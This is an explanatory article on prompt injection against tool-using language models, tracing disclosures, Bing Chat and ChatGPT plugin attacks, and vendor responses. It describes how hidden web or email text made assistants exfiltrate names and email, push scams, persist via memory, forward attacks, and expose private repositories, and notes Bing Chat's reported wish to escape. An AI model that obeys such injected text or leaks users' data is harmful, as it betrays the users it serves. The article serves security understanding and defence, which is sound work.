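# How Security Researchers' Warnings Have Shaped the Deployment of Tool-Using Language Models

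## How tool-using language models work and why text can hijack them

A tool-using language model is one whose output can trigger actions in other software, such as a web request, an email or a command. When such a model takes many steps towards a goal and chooses each step itself, developers call it an agent. Since 2023 AI companies have built both into search engines, email programs, web browsers and programming tools. Security researchers have warned throughout that text from outside these products, such as a web page or a stranger's email, can change what the model does with its tools. In this attack, called prompt injection, text in the model's input (its prompt) overrides the instructions of its developer or user. The first known private warning reached OpenAI in May 2022, before most of these products existed.

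### The tool-call loop

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and continues it one token at a time. It can write an email but needs ordinary software around it to send one. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the model produces a structured request, which code on the developer's side or on Anthropic's servers then carries out.

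OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks tool use into five steps, using a question about the weather in Paris as the example. The developer's software first sends the model the user's question and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model replies with a tool call, in this case the name of a weather tool and the word "Paris". The software looks up the weather. It then sends the model a second input containing the question, the tool call and the result. The model either writes its answer or makes another tool call, which the software handles in the same way.

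A tool's result usually comes back as plain text. Temperatures, web pages, emails and the descriptions of the tools themselves all enter the model's input in the same way. Developers can force a tool call to fit an exact format, so that the model can't leave the city out of a weather request, for example, but this doesn't ensure that the user wanted the call.

That leaves the software in the middle as the place where a developer can refuse an action. It may hold an allow-list, a list of the only addresses or actions a program may use. It may also stop for user confirmation, where a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. An allow-list is a deterministic control, meaning that ordinary code enforces it with the same result whatever text the model has received. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, so it holds much of the control,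 and several searches may happen before the developer's program sees a reply.

### A worked example: summarising an email

Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to her inbox to summarise her latest email. The model produces a call to the mail tool, and the software fetches the email and adds its text to the model's input. The stranger who wrote the email has included a line addressed to the assistant, claiming that the user wants her password-reset messages forwarded to an outside address.

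The input now holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's line, one after another. The model could plausibly continue that text with a summary or with a second tool call that finds and forwards the messages. If it produces the tool call, the mail software sends the messages without anyone guessing a password or any component malfunctioning, because the request is well-formed and comes from a program that has permission to send mail.

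Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about the problem on his weblog since 2022, gives much the same example. "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens," Willison (2025) wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Vendors label each passage as the developer's, the user's or a tool's, and they train their models not to obey instructions in tool results. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source of a passage more by how it sounds than by its label.

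The email attack is an indirect prompt injection, a term that Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper. The hostile text sits in content that the model fetches, not in anything the user typed. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also attributes the attack to a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Jailbreaking is a separate problem in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection because they see an embarrassing answer as the model vendor's problem, not theirs.

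Superhuman, an email program with a built-in assistant, had almost exactly the flaw in the example. Willison describes the attack in *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. When a user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, one untrusted message caused it to submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an online form that the attacker owned. The company fixed the flaw in January 2026.

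Newer models resist such attempts much better. In June 2026 Willison reported on a public challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval, who invited people to email his assistant and make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts, and all failed. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with written rules against acting on the content of emails. This is good evidence about one set-up and the people who tried to break it. Willison still advised against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

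### Discovery and naming

The AI security company Preamble had found the flaw earlier, while testing GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI sold to developers, on classification tasks. It noticed that text in the input could make the model abandon the task. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the company's private report to OpenAI to 3 May 2022. Preamble says OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May. According to its *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, there was no quick fix, and the flaw was still present months later.

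The attack became public on 11 September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which he asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt even when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security exploit and proposed the name "prompt injection". Willison later acknowledged that a Twitter user had used the term earlier, on 13 May, when asking whether services built on GPT-3 were open to "a prompt-injection attack".

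Within days people were using the trick to make a recruitment company's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work, post nonsense and threats. In a second post on 16 September, *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted, "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" He argued that no number of tests could prove that some untried phrasing would not get through, and that anyone able to write a sentence could look for one. Each new version of a model might also interpret prompts differently, so a developer would have to start the defensive work again.

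Preamble released its correspondence on 22 September because the issue was in the news and attackers were already using it, according to a comment by its researcher Jon Cefalu under Schneier on Security's *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022). Two papers by outside researchers, *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) and *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), credit Preamble with the first report, but both cite Preamble's own page, so they are not quite independent evidence. Preamble also has a commercial interest in the claim, since it holds a patent on defences, which *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) describes. Nothing in the other accounts contradicts Preamble's dates. If those dates are right, OpenAI knew of the flaw for about four months before the public did, at a time when the usual harm was a silly or offensive reply.

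### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types, such as a username to look up. A visitor can then type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database runs it. One unprotected field may be enough to let an attacker copy or alter everything in the database.

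Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the username, and sends the username separately. The database then treats the username only as a value, whatever characters it contains. In September 2022 Willison hoped for a similar arrangement in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with these two slots. Text injected into the data slot could still hijack that model. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that such a separation was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build on the models of the time.

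*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why text can hijack a language model. He wrote it for security staff who assumed that the two problems were alike. A database executes commands and stores values in separate operations, so a developer can make it treat an input only as a value. A language model has a single operation, predicting the next token from all the text so far. David C accepts that developers can try to detect attacks, train models to rank instructions above data, or mark the data as data. But these methods all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, and he thinks the problem may never be completely mitigated.

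He suggests instead seeing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. He thinks this flaw can be fixed in ordinary programs but not in language models. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker may gain whatever access the model's tools provide, and use deterministic controls to limit what the tools can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for it. Some later designs separate instructions from data in the software around the model.

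Selvi, writing for the security firm NCC Group in December 2022, was less pessimistic. He agreed that nothing like a parameterised query existed, and advised companies that had not yet adopted such models to wait. For companies that already had, he thought that enough layers of filtering and monitoring could make a harmful attack nearly impossible in practice. Willison had already rejected this reasoning, arguing that if a defence stops 99% of attacks, somebody will eventually find one that gets through. The dispute depends largely on how easily an attacker can try again. Selvi himself found that the same text might fail at first and succeed on a later attempt, which supports Willison's view.

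In October 2025, as OpenAI was launching an agent, its chief information security officer conceded that prompt injection was "a frontier, unsolved security problem", in a statement that Willison quoted with approval. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection*, about the company's web browser, compares the problem to online scams, which keep evolving and require continual work on defences.

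### The lethal trifecta

Nobody can promise that a model will ignore hostile text, so much practical advice is about limiting what the text can achieve. In June 2025 Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An assistant with all three can exfiltrate data, which means sending private data to an outsider without the owner's consent. The email assistant has all three by design, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send mail.

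The attack fails if any one of the three is missing. An assistant without private data has nothing worth stealing, one that never reads strangers' text can't receive an attacker's instructions, and one that can't send data out can't leak it even if it follows those instructions. An email assistant needs both private data and strangers' messages to be useful, so vendors usually restrict its ability to send data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the outbound requests that could carry data away. Willison welcomed it because the limits are deterministic, but added that its existence implies weaker protection in ChatGPT's default settings.

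Preventing data theft is hard because software can send data out in many ways. Loading an image from a web address sends that address to the server that hosts the image, and the address can contain stolen text. Superhuman allowed images from one of Google's domains, but that domain also hosts Google Forms, which stores data sent this way.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. A hijacked assistant with no way to send data out can still delete files or give its user a false summary, and OpenAI warns that injected text may affect the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers even in Lockdown Mode. David C recommends a broader rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under that rule, a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges, so an assistant reading a stranger's email could do no more than the stranger could.

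### How a warning reaches a vendor

Researchers who find a software flaw normally follow coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the vendor and publish it after a fix or a deadline, so that users have some protection before attackers learn the details. Many vendors also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a scope the vendor defines. A recognised vulnerability may receive a CVE, a number that identifies it in a public catalogue. McHugh and colleagues discuss one such case, CVE-2024-5565, in which a manipulated prompt could lead a program to run an attacker's code.

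The system of reporting flaws privately before publishing them was designed for defects that a vendor can repair, and it works less well for prompt injection. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy them into new documents, where they could act again. Microsoft had 144 days before publication in July 2026, but Willison noted that no mitigation covered the whole class of attack by the end of that period. Responding slowly to reports is also risky. Cline, which makes a coding agent, did not deal promptly with a private report, and an anonymous attacker used the flaw to publish an unauthorised version of its software.

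Whether a vendor pays a bounty is a poor guide to whether it took a report seriously. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that Claude could leak a user's name, home city and employer through the web addresses it visited. Anthropic fixed the problem but paid him nothing, saying its staff had already found it.

### Four kinds of response

Vendors' responses fall into four kinds based on what the vendor does to the product, which matters more here than what it pays or how it words its reply. Rehberger, who has reported many of these flaws, gives an example of each.

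| Response | What the vendor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Closes the reported route | Microsoft 365 Copilot could hide the contents of a user's inbox in a link. Microsoft learned of this after its discovery in February 2024 and fixed it in July. |
| Partly mitigated | Narrows the route but leaves a gap | OpenAI added a check on the addresses from which ChatGPT loads images. In December 2023 the mobile apps were still vulnerable. |
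| Left to the user | Keeps the capability and relies on a warning or on user confirmation | An attacker could steal email through a ChatGPT plugin made by Zapier. The remedy was to ask the user before sending an email. |
| Declined | Makes no change, whether it rejects the report or leaves it open | Hidden text in a document could make the AI features in Google Docs produce a scam message. Rehberger reported this in June 2023, and it was unresolved in December 2024. |

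"Fixed" means that the company closed the route described in the report. Microsoft stopped Copilot from leaking mail through that kind of link, which is narrower than stopping the model from following a stranger's instructions. Separating "partly mitigated" from "left to the user" also takes some judgement. A confirmation step changes the product and will stop some attacks, but it belongs under "left to the user" because the last defence is a person who has to read the request, notice that something is wrong and refuse it.

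## Bing Chat and the first list of predicted attacks, 2023

### WebGPT, 2021

OpenAI gave a language model live access to the web more than a year before Microsoft did so in Bing, and its researchers described what they thought could go wrong. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) presented a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. At each step the model received the question and part of the current page, and replied with a command from a short list: run a Bing search, follow a link, scroll, or quote a passage as a reference. The software ignored anything else the model wrote. People preferred the best version's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time.

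In the paper's short section on the risks of live web access, Nakano and colleagues worried mainly that the model might affect the world in unintended ways. If it could fill in forms, for instance, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and training would probably reinforce that behavior. They judged this risk very low for WebGPT, which could only query Bing and follow existing links, and was far too weak to get around those limits. For more capable models, they wanted a heavier burden of proof that web access was safe, even during training. They also suggested "tripwire tests" to catch a model early if it exploited its access.

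That section does not cover pages written to take control of the model. The omission is understandable, since Preamble did not report prompt injection until months later and WebGPT had no private data to steal. A hostile page could at worst have spoiled an answer. Nakano and colleagues did worry that users would trust WebGPT's answers too much because they came with citations, even though it sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources.

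### The launch of Bing Chat

Microsoft launched Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview with a waiting list. In its announcement, Microsoft (2023) said it would extend the preview to millions of people within weeks. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which the public had not yet seen. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that the software sent the model the user's message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's own instructions and text from the top search results. A sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could also read the page the user had open, for example to summarise a long financial report. Anyone who could write on a web page could therefore get text into the model's input.

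The first successful attack, a direct one, came a day later. Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, typed a request that made Bing Chat reveal its hidden instructions, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023).

The chatbot's behavior soon drew far more attention than its security. According to Fortune (2023), it told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Microsoft conceded in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke replies outside the chatbot's "designed tone", and added that it could not develop such a product "solely in the lab".

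On 17 February Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a limit of five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. Bing Chat also stopped discussing itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. Four days later Microsoft said its internal testing would not typically have found long chats, and that it was already working to allow them again. The limit per conversation rose to six exchanges and then, as Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported, to ten, with a daily limit of 120.

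Microsoft had some warning of this problem. Popular Science found that users in India had complained about a test version in November 2022. OpenAI had advised Microsoft to integrate the model more slowly, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the company had not launched immediately because it first had to build a "safety harness". A New Yorker investigation, later reported by the Indian newspaper Madhyamam, found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without clearance from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 there, then confirmed it.

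OpenAI's reported advice was about inaccurate or bizarre answers, so it isn't evidence that anyone had warned Microsoft about hostile web pages. But if Preamble's dates are right, OpenAI had known about prompt injection since the previous May.

### The threat model

Sixteen days after the launch, *More than you've asked for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues assumed an outsider with no access to the model or the victim's account, who only has to put text where the model will read it. The text might be on a web page that a search engine finds, or in an email to the victim. A short passage could also direct the model to longer instructions elsewhere.

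Security researchers compared a model reading untrusted text to a computer running a stranger's program. A web page had already changed Bing Chat's behaviour by accident. When a user who had criticised the chatbot online asked it to look him up, it read his post and became hostile towards him.

Greshake and colleagues had no access to Bing Chat at this stage. They built a mock assistant on a GPT-3 model, with simulated tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading an address book and sending email. The tools returned text prepared by the researchers and could not reach real websites or mailboxes. In one test, a hidden passage of 34 tokens, under 2% of the text given to the model, made the assistant fetch further instructions from the attacker.

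Other attacks barely worked. The model was poor at persuading a user to give his real name, and it often lost track of the attacker's aim after a few exchanges. Greshake and colleagues expected such attacks to become more effective, because a model that follows instructions better should also follow an attacker's instructions better. This prediction was uncomfortable for developers, who were working hard to improve that ability.

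### The tests on Bing Chat

Greshake told Vice that the researchers got access to Bing Chat soon after publishing (*Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*). They had a working demonstration by 1 March. Willison called feeding chatbots arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble". The full results appeared that May in a revision of the paper, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023).

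The researchers attacked Bing Chat with web pages stored on their own computers to avoid exposing other people. They hid instructions in parts of each page that a browser doesn't display, opened the page in Edge and chatted through the sidebar. The attack could work even if the user didn't ask about the page.

In one session, a researcher played a journalist who asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then began asking about his plans, his work and whether he wrote under his real name. Once he gave his name, Bing Chat put a scrambled version of it into a link and urged him to click. Clicking would have sent the name to whoever ran the site. The hidden text contained instructions to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but suggested no topics or techniques. Greshake and colleagues concluded that an attacker may only need to state a goal and can leave the model to work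 out the conversation.

Bing Chat also told users that they had won a gift card and must verify their account to claim it, and it presented a malicious link as an urgent browser update. Other pages made it give wrong summaries of search results, slant its political answers towards a reader described on the page, and deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. When a page contained an instruction to avoid The New York Times, Bing Chat searched for evidence against the newspaper and cited an article that didn't support its claim. Others made it stall or search for garbled terms.

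Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it did not block the same kind of text when it arrived through a web page. Greshake and colleagues inferred that Microsoft was filtering what users typed and what the chatbot wrote, but not what it read. *The new Bing*, which Microsoft updated in April, fits that inference. It describes filters on search queries, chat messages and generated responses, and measurements of jailbreaks, harmful content and unsupported statements, but does not mention hostile instructions in web text. It lists reliance on search results as a safety measure because Microsoft was using web pages to keep the model's answers factual, although attackers could use those same pages to reach the model.

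### The tests on mock assistants and on Copilot

Bing Chat couldn't send email or act on a user's accounts, so the researchers tested the more ambitious attacks on mock assistants, most of them now running on GPT-4. One assistant read an email containing hidden instructions, looked through the user's address book and forwarded the message to everyone in it. Another checked an attacker's server for new instructions before answering each question. A third saved part of the attack in its memory. After the researchers reset this assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, which reactivated the attack.

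The researchers also tested attacks on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers, by planting text in a software package the programmer had open. This worked in small examples, but much less well in larger programs. They could not tell how serious the problem was in practice, because Copilot's method for choosing which files to read was secret.

### What the experiments could not show

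Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates. They argued that a fair measurement would have to cover many topics, phrasings and kinds of user over long conversations, and left that for later work. Their results show that each attack was possible, but give little idea how often it would work on real users. Some of Bing Chat's false statements were so blatant that many people would have seen through them. However, the attack texts often worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left their own spelling mistakes in the texts to show how little skill was needed.

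The researchers did not test an attack planted on a public page for Bing's search engine to find, although some people had already put instructions for chatbots on their personal pages and reported an effect. They also had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and email. A hijacked model could do the most damage in these products. Their email test used one mock assistant, which forwarded one message. It showed how an attack could spread, but not whether the message would have taken over the assistants that received it.

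### The predictions

The two versions of the paper list many possible attacks. Seven are specific enough to check against later events, and the evidence for them in 2023 varied a good deal.

| Prediction | What Greshake and colleagues expected | Evidence in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | An assistant sends a user's personal data, emails or passwords to an attacker | Bing Chat extracted a name in conversation and put it in a link |
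| Fraud | An assistant promotes scams that users trust because a search engine recommends them | Bing Chat offered a false prize |
| Remote control | An assistant keeps returning to an attacker's server for new orders | Mock assistant only |
| Persistence through memory | An attack saved in memory takes effect again in later sessions | Mock assistant only |
| Self-spreading messages | An assistant forwards an attack to other people, whose assistants do the same | Mock assistant only, and only the first step |
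| Manipulated answers | An assistant gives false or biased summaries, or hides a source | Several examples on Bing Chat |
| Spread between agents | An attack passes from one agent to others, or deceives an agent that supervises them | None; proposed for future research |

Some of these attacks have since moved beyond mock-ups. The self-copying Word documents that Måløy reported in 2026, for example, closely resemble the self-spreading email.

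Greshake and colleagues tied most of their predictions to developers connecting models to more tools and supervising them less, which would let a hijacked model do more with fewer people to notice. They doubted that users could make up for the reduced supervision. A very careful person might catch an attack by checking the output, they wrote, but users cannot "observe every sub-operation" of such an application. In the memory test, for instance, nothing looked wrong to the user between the first infection and its return. This warning is among the paper's most useful because vendors later relied heavily on user confirmation.

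Greshake and colleagues also distinguished their attacks from the more speculative dangers that discussions of AI safety sometimes centred on, such as future models that seek power. They thought those dangers worth studying, but argued that their own attacks were possible with existing technology, gave criminals a reason to try them, and could harm people immediately. The main danger Nakano and colleagues had considered was a model misusing the web by itself, and they reasonably judged WebGPT too weak for that. An injected model needs no aims of its own, because the attacker supplies them, so a developer could show that a model would not misuse the web by itself and still leave it vulnerable to injection.

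Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, shared the concern. In MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), he predicted that web-connected assistants would be "pretty much a disaster" for security and privacy.

### Disclosure and Microsoft's response

Greshake and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but called it a "grey area" whether they had discovered a vulnerability in the usual sense. They had found a new way to deliver text that steers a language model, with much worse consequences, but everyone already knew that text could steer one. They thought a clear-cut defence would be difficult at best, and gave this as a reason to publish, since users needed to know about the risk and their number was about to grow enormously. By early May, Microsoft (2023) had reported more than half a billion chats in 90 days.

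Microsoft told Vice that it was taking "appropriate action" and that the technique was "viable only in the preview version of Edge". OpenAI did not reply. Microsoft's statement was accurate about the demonstration, which depended on the sidebar, but the danger that Greshake and colleagues described arose whenever a model read untrusted text, by whatever route. According to release notes from about the same time, Microsoft made the feature more dependable by fixing a problem in which Bing Chat sometimes failed to recognise the page a user was browsing.

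Microsoft blocked some attacks. It stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on GitHub's web-hosting service, where the researchers had put their demonstration. It also fixed a flaw that let data leak through images, which Rehberger describes in *Bing Chat*, on his blog Embrace The Red. In late April Cristiano Giardina, an entrepreneur, set up a website whose hidden text brought back the Sydney personality for anyone who opened Bing Chat's sidebar there. The site had more than 1,000 visitors in a day. The trick stopped working in mid-May, so Giardina pasted the same text into a Word document on Microsoft's cloud service, and it worked again for a while.

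Microsoft said that it was blocking suspicious websites and improving the filters on text before it reached the model. This was a partial mitigation, though it did extend filtering to what the chatbot read. Within ten days of launch, the company had limited the length of chats, a blunt deterministic control that caused most users little disruption. It had no similarly undisruptive limit for hostile pages, because reading the web was the purpose of the product. Bing Chat kept its ability to read the web, and in November 2023 Microsoft renamed the product Copilot in Bing.

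## ChatGPT plugins, 2023 to 2024

### How plugins worked

On 23 March 2023, four weeks after Greshake and colleagues published their first paper, OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to other companies' services through plugins. Twelve companies had built the first ones, including the travel agency Expedia and the grocery service Instacart. Another, from Zapier, could read a user's email, files and workplace messages. OpenAI added a web browser and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model has written. Unlike Bing Chat, ChatGPT with plugins could act on a user's accounts.

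According to OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT plugins*, the main item a developer had to supply was a manifest, a short file with the plugin's name, contact details and login method. It included one description for users and another for the model. It also linked to a specification that listed the plugin's operations, such as searching for flights, and the data each one needed.

When a user switched on a plugin, ChatGPT's software added the plugin's description for the model and its list of operations to the model's input. The plugin's developer could therefore add text to that input before the user asked for anything, and the user might never see that text. Plugin calls then followed the usual tool-call loop, with the developer's server supplying the results.

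All the plugins in a conversation shared the same input. This let the model combine them, for example to find a flight with one and a hotel for the same dates with another. A reply from one plugin could also influence what the model did with another, and the model could send anything the user had typed for one purpose to any of the plugins.

### What OpenAI knew and what it restricted

OpenAI knew of some of the risks before launch because it had asked a red team of staff and outsiders to attack the system. The team found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI published these findings on launch day and said they had shaped its safeguards, but did not specify a remedy for each one.

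As one safeguard, OpenAI released plugins gradually, starting with a small number of developers and paying subscribers and planning to admit more people as it learned. A gradual release limits how many people an undiscovered flaw can harm, but it doesn't protect those who already have access, and the protection weakens as more people join.

OpenAI also restricted its own browser to GET requests, which fetch pages. The browser could not submit forms, so a hostile page couldn't use it to place an order that required one. OpenAI said this "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks. The browser still read hostile text, and it could still leak private data in the web addresses it requested. OpenAI's later post *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* describes this kind of theft.

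The code interpreter ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, systems and networks a program can reach. OpenAI blocked its internet access and capped the computing resources for each session. Even if an attacker influenced the code, it could not contact the attacker's server or break into other computers. OpenAI accepted that this made the tool less useful and called it "the right initial tradeoff". The sandbox was a strong deterministic control, but it couldn't stop hostile text in an uploaded file from distorting the model's answer.

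Neither restriction applied to other companies' plugins, which ran on their developers' servers. For those plugins, OpenAI relied mostly on rules and a review before listing. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) lists several of the rules, including that ChatGPT would communicate only with a plugin's own domain and that developers had to ask for confirmation before changing a user's data. The domain rule offered little protection against a plugin that fetched web pages, since its server could contact any address on ChatGPT's behalf.

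### A web page that read a user's email

In May 2023 Rehberger showed in *ChatGPT Plugins* that text on a web page could make ChatGPT use a plugin the user had not asked for, in this case to search for flights through Expedia. *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, published by Tom's Hardware, describes how a reporter reproduced this by adding an instruction to a copy of an article. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly, then wrote that it was time to plan the trip and showed three flights from Seattle to Hawaii.

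The reporter would still have had to book the flight himself. He also said that a model might follow such instructions half the time or less, but thought a 10% success rate would satisfy a thief who could reach enough people.

On 19 May Rehberger demonstrated a much more harmful version. A user asked ChatGPT to visit a page through WebPilot, a third-party browsing plugin. Text on the page made ChatGPT fetch the user's latest email through Zapier, summarise it and send the summary to Rehberger's server inside a web address. Willison (2023), in *4 posts tagged “chatgpt-plugins”*, called it the first working theft of private data through ChatGPT plugins he had seen. Thacker (2023) pointed out that an attacker with access to someone's email may be able to take over most of their other accounts.

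WebPilot supplied the hostile text and the way to send data out, and Zapier supplied the private data. A reviewer who tested WebPilot alone would have found little private data to steal. The danger depended on which plugins the user had enabled together, which neither plugin's developer could control.

Greshake and colleagues had predicted this attack and tested parts of it on mock assistants. Rehberger got it working on a commercial product less than two months after OpenAI launched plugins. He publicly asked OpenAI why no "human in the loop" had to confirm each action. OpenAI recommended such a step in its own safety advice, but Rehberger found that users had little or no control over what ChatGPT did with plugins.

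### The confused deputy problem

Rehberger wrote in Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* that ChatGPT had become a confused deputy. Zapier's users gave ChatGPT access to their accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account in another without receiving the password. When ChatGPT requested the latest email, Zapier could confirm that the request came from ChatGPT and that the user had authorised it to make such requests. But Zapier could not check whether the user wanted that particular email, and ChatGPT could not reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those on the web page.

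Rehberger named the new attack "cross plugin request forgery" after cross-site request forgery, which exploits a similar weakness in web browsers. In cross-site request forgery, a web page causes a visitor's browser to send a command that the visitor is authorized to give, such as one that changes the firewall settings on a home router.

The comparison with forged browser requests does not hold for reading data, as Rehberger noted in Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. An attacker who forges a browser request can usually change something but cannot see the reply. ChatGPT receives the reply, and a hijacked model can pass it on, so even looking something up can be harmful. A rule that requires confirmation only for changes to a user's data would not have stopped the theft of the email.

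Rehberger wanted OpenAI to disable by default one plugin's ability to trigger another, especially when the second could act on the user's behalf. He also suggested showing users what data was about to be sent out, and isolating the model that reads untrusted text from the one that controls the tools. These changes would have made plugins harder to combine, and combining them was a large part of their appeal.

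### Zapier's fix and OpenAI's rule

Zapier responded promptly by requiring users to approve requests while logged in to its own service. Rehberger considered the login essential because a hijacked ChatGPT might otherwise open the approval link itself. This was a sound fix for one plugin, but it made the plugin slower to use. Saif, the developer of another email plugin, complained in the OpenAI forum post *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?* that approving every request on Zapier's website made the experience worse. He asked what OpenAI was doing about the problem and whether there was a middle ground.

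OpenAI responded with a new rule for its plugin store, saying it would reject plugins that took actions without the user's confirmation. Rehberger welcomed the rule and felt "slightly responsible" for it, but soon found that OpenAI was not enforcing it. For Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he collected details of all 445 plugins then in the store and identified the 51 that used OAuth, since these probably had access to personal accounts. He tested a few and found more that were vulnerable to the attack, but his sample was too small to show how common the flaw was.

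One of them, Chat with Code, could manage a programmer's code repositories on GitHub. In a demonstration in June, Rehberger used a web page to make ChatGPT switch a user's private repositories to public. The attack could also create new repositories and steal private code. By then, Rehberger had contacted OpenAI at least four times about such problems, with little response. He had also written to many plugin developers, some of whom did not reply, and concluded that warning them individually could not keep up with the store's growth.

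OpenAI removed the Chat with Code plugin after a Reddit user complained that ChatGPT had posted an issue on GitHub "by itself", apparently by accident. The removal came a few hours after the story reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. OpenAI said the plugin had broken the confirmation rule. The timing suggests that public attention prompted the removal when Rehberger's reports had not, although OpenAI may already have been considering it. Other plugins remained vulnerable, and Rehberger still described the enforcement as inconsistent in a later Embrace the Red post, *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*.

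### A study of the plugin store

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner examined the store more systematically. They listed ways that users, plugins and ChatGPT could harm one another, drawing partly on earlier research into phone apps and websites. They downloaded the manifests and specifications of 268 plugins available on 6 June 2023. When a plugin seemed capable of an attack on the list, they installed and tested it, and they revised the list as they learned more. By 1 August, the day after they finished, the store had 799 plugins.

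Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner looked for plugin behaviour that a malicious developer could exploit, even if its actual cause was a bug or careless design. They did not attack anyone or accuse the developers of malice. *LLM Platform Security* (2024), the conference version of their study, gives the number of plugins that showed each capability.

| What the plugin could do | Plugins | Example |
|---|---|---|
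| Manipulate users | 37 | A travel plugin could show its most profitable tickets instead of the cheapest (hypothetical) |
| Collect too much user data | 35 | PDF Exporter received a user's login details as part of a conversation |
| Take over an account on another service | 27 | A plugin with access to GitHub could misuse it |
| Capture requests on a whole topic | 14 | Expedia's description instructed ChatGPT to use it for all travel queries |
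| Capture requests meant for another service | 12 | Lexi Shopper received Amazon queries even when the user had ruled out third parties |
| Take control of the ChatGPT session | 6 | AMZPRO made ChatGPT answer only in English |
| Take control of the user's computer | 2 | ChatSSHPlug asked for passwords or private keys to users' servers |

AMZPRO, a plugin that helped people write Amazon product listings, is a harmless example of a serious weakness. Its description contained an instruction to reply in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the user's language, but with AMZPRO enabled it answered in English for the whole session, even if the user never used the plugin. A hostile developer could have put harmful instructions in a plugin's description in the same way.

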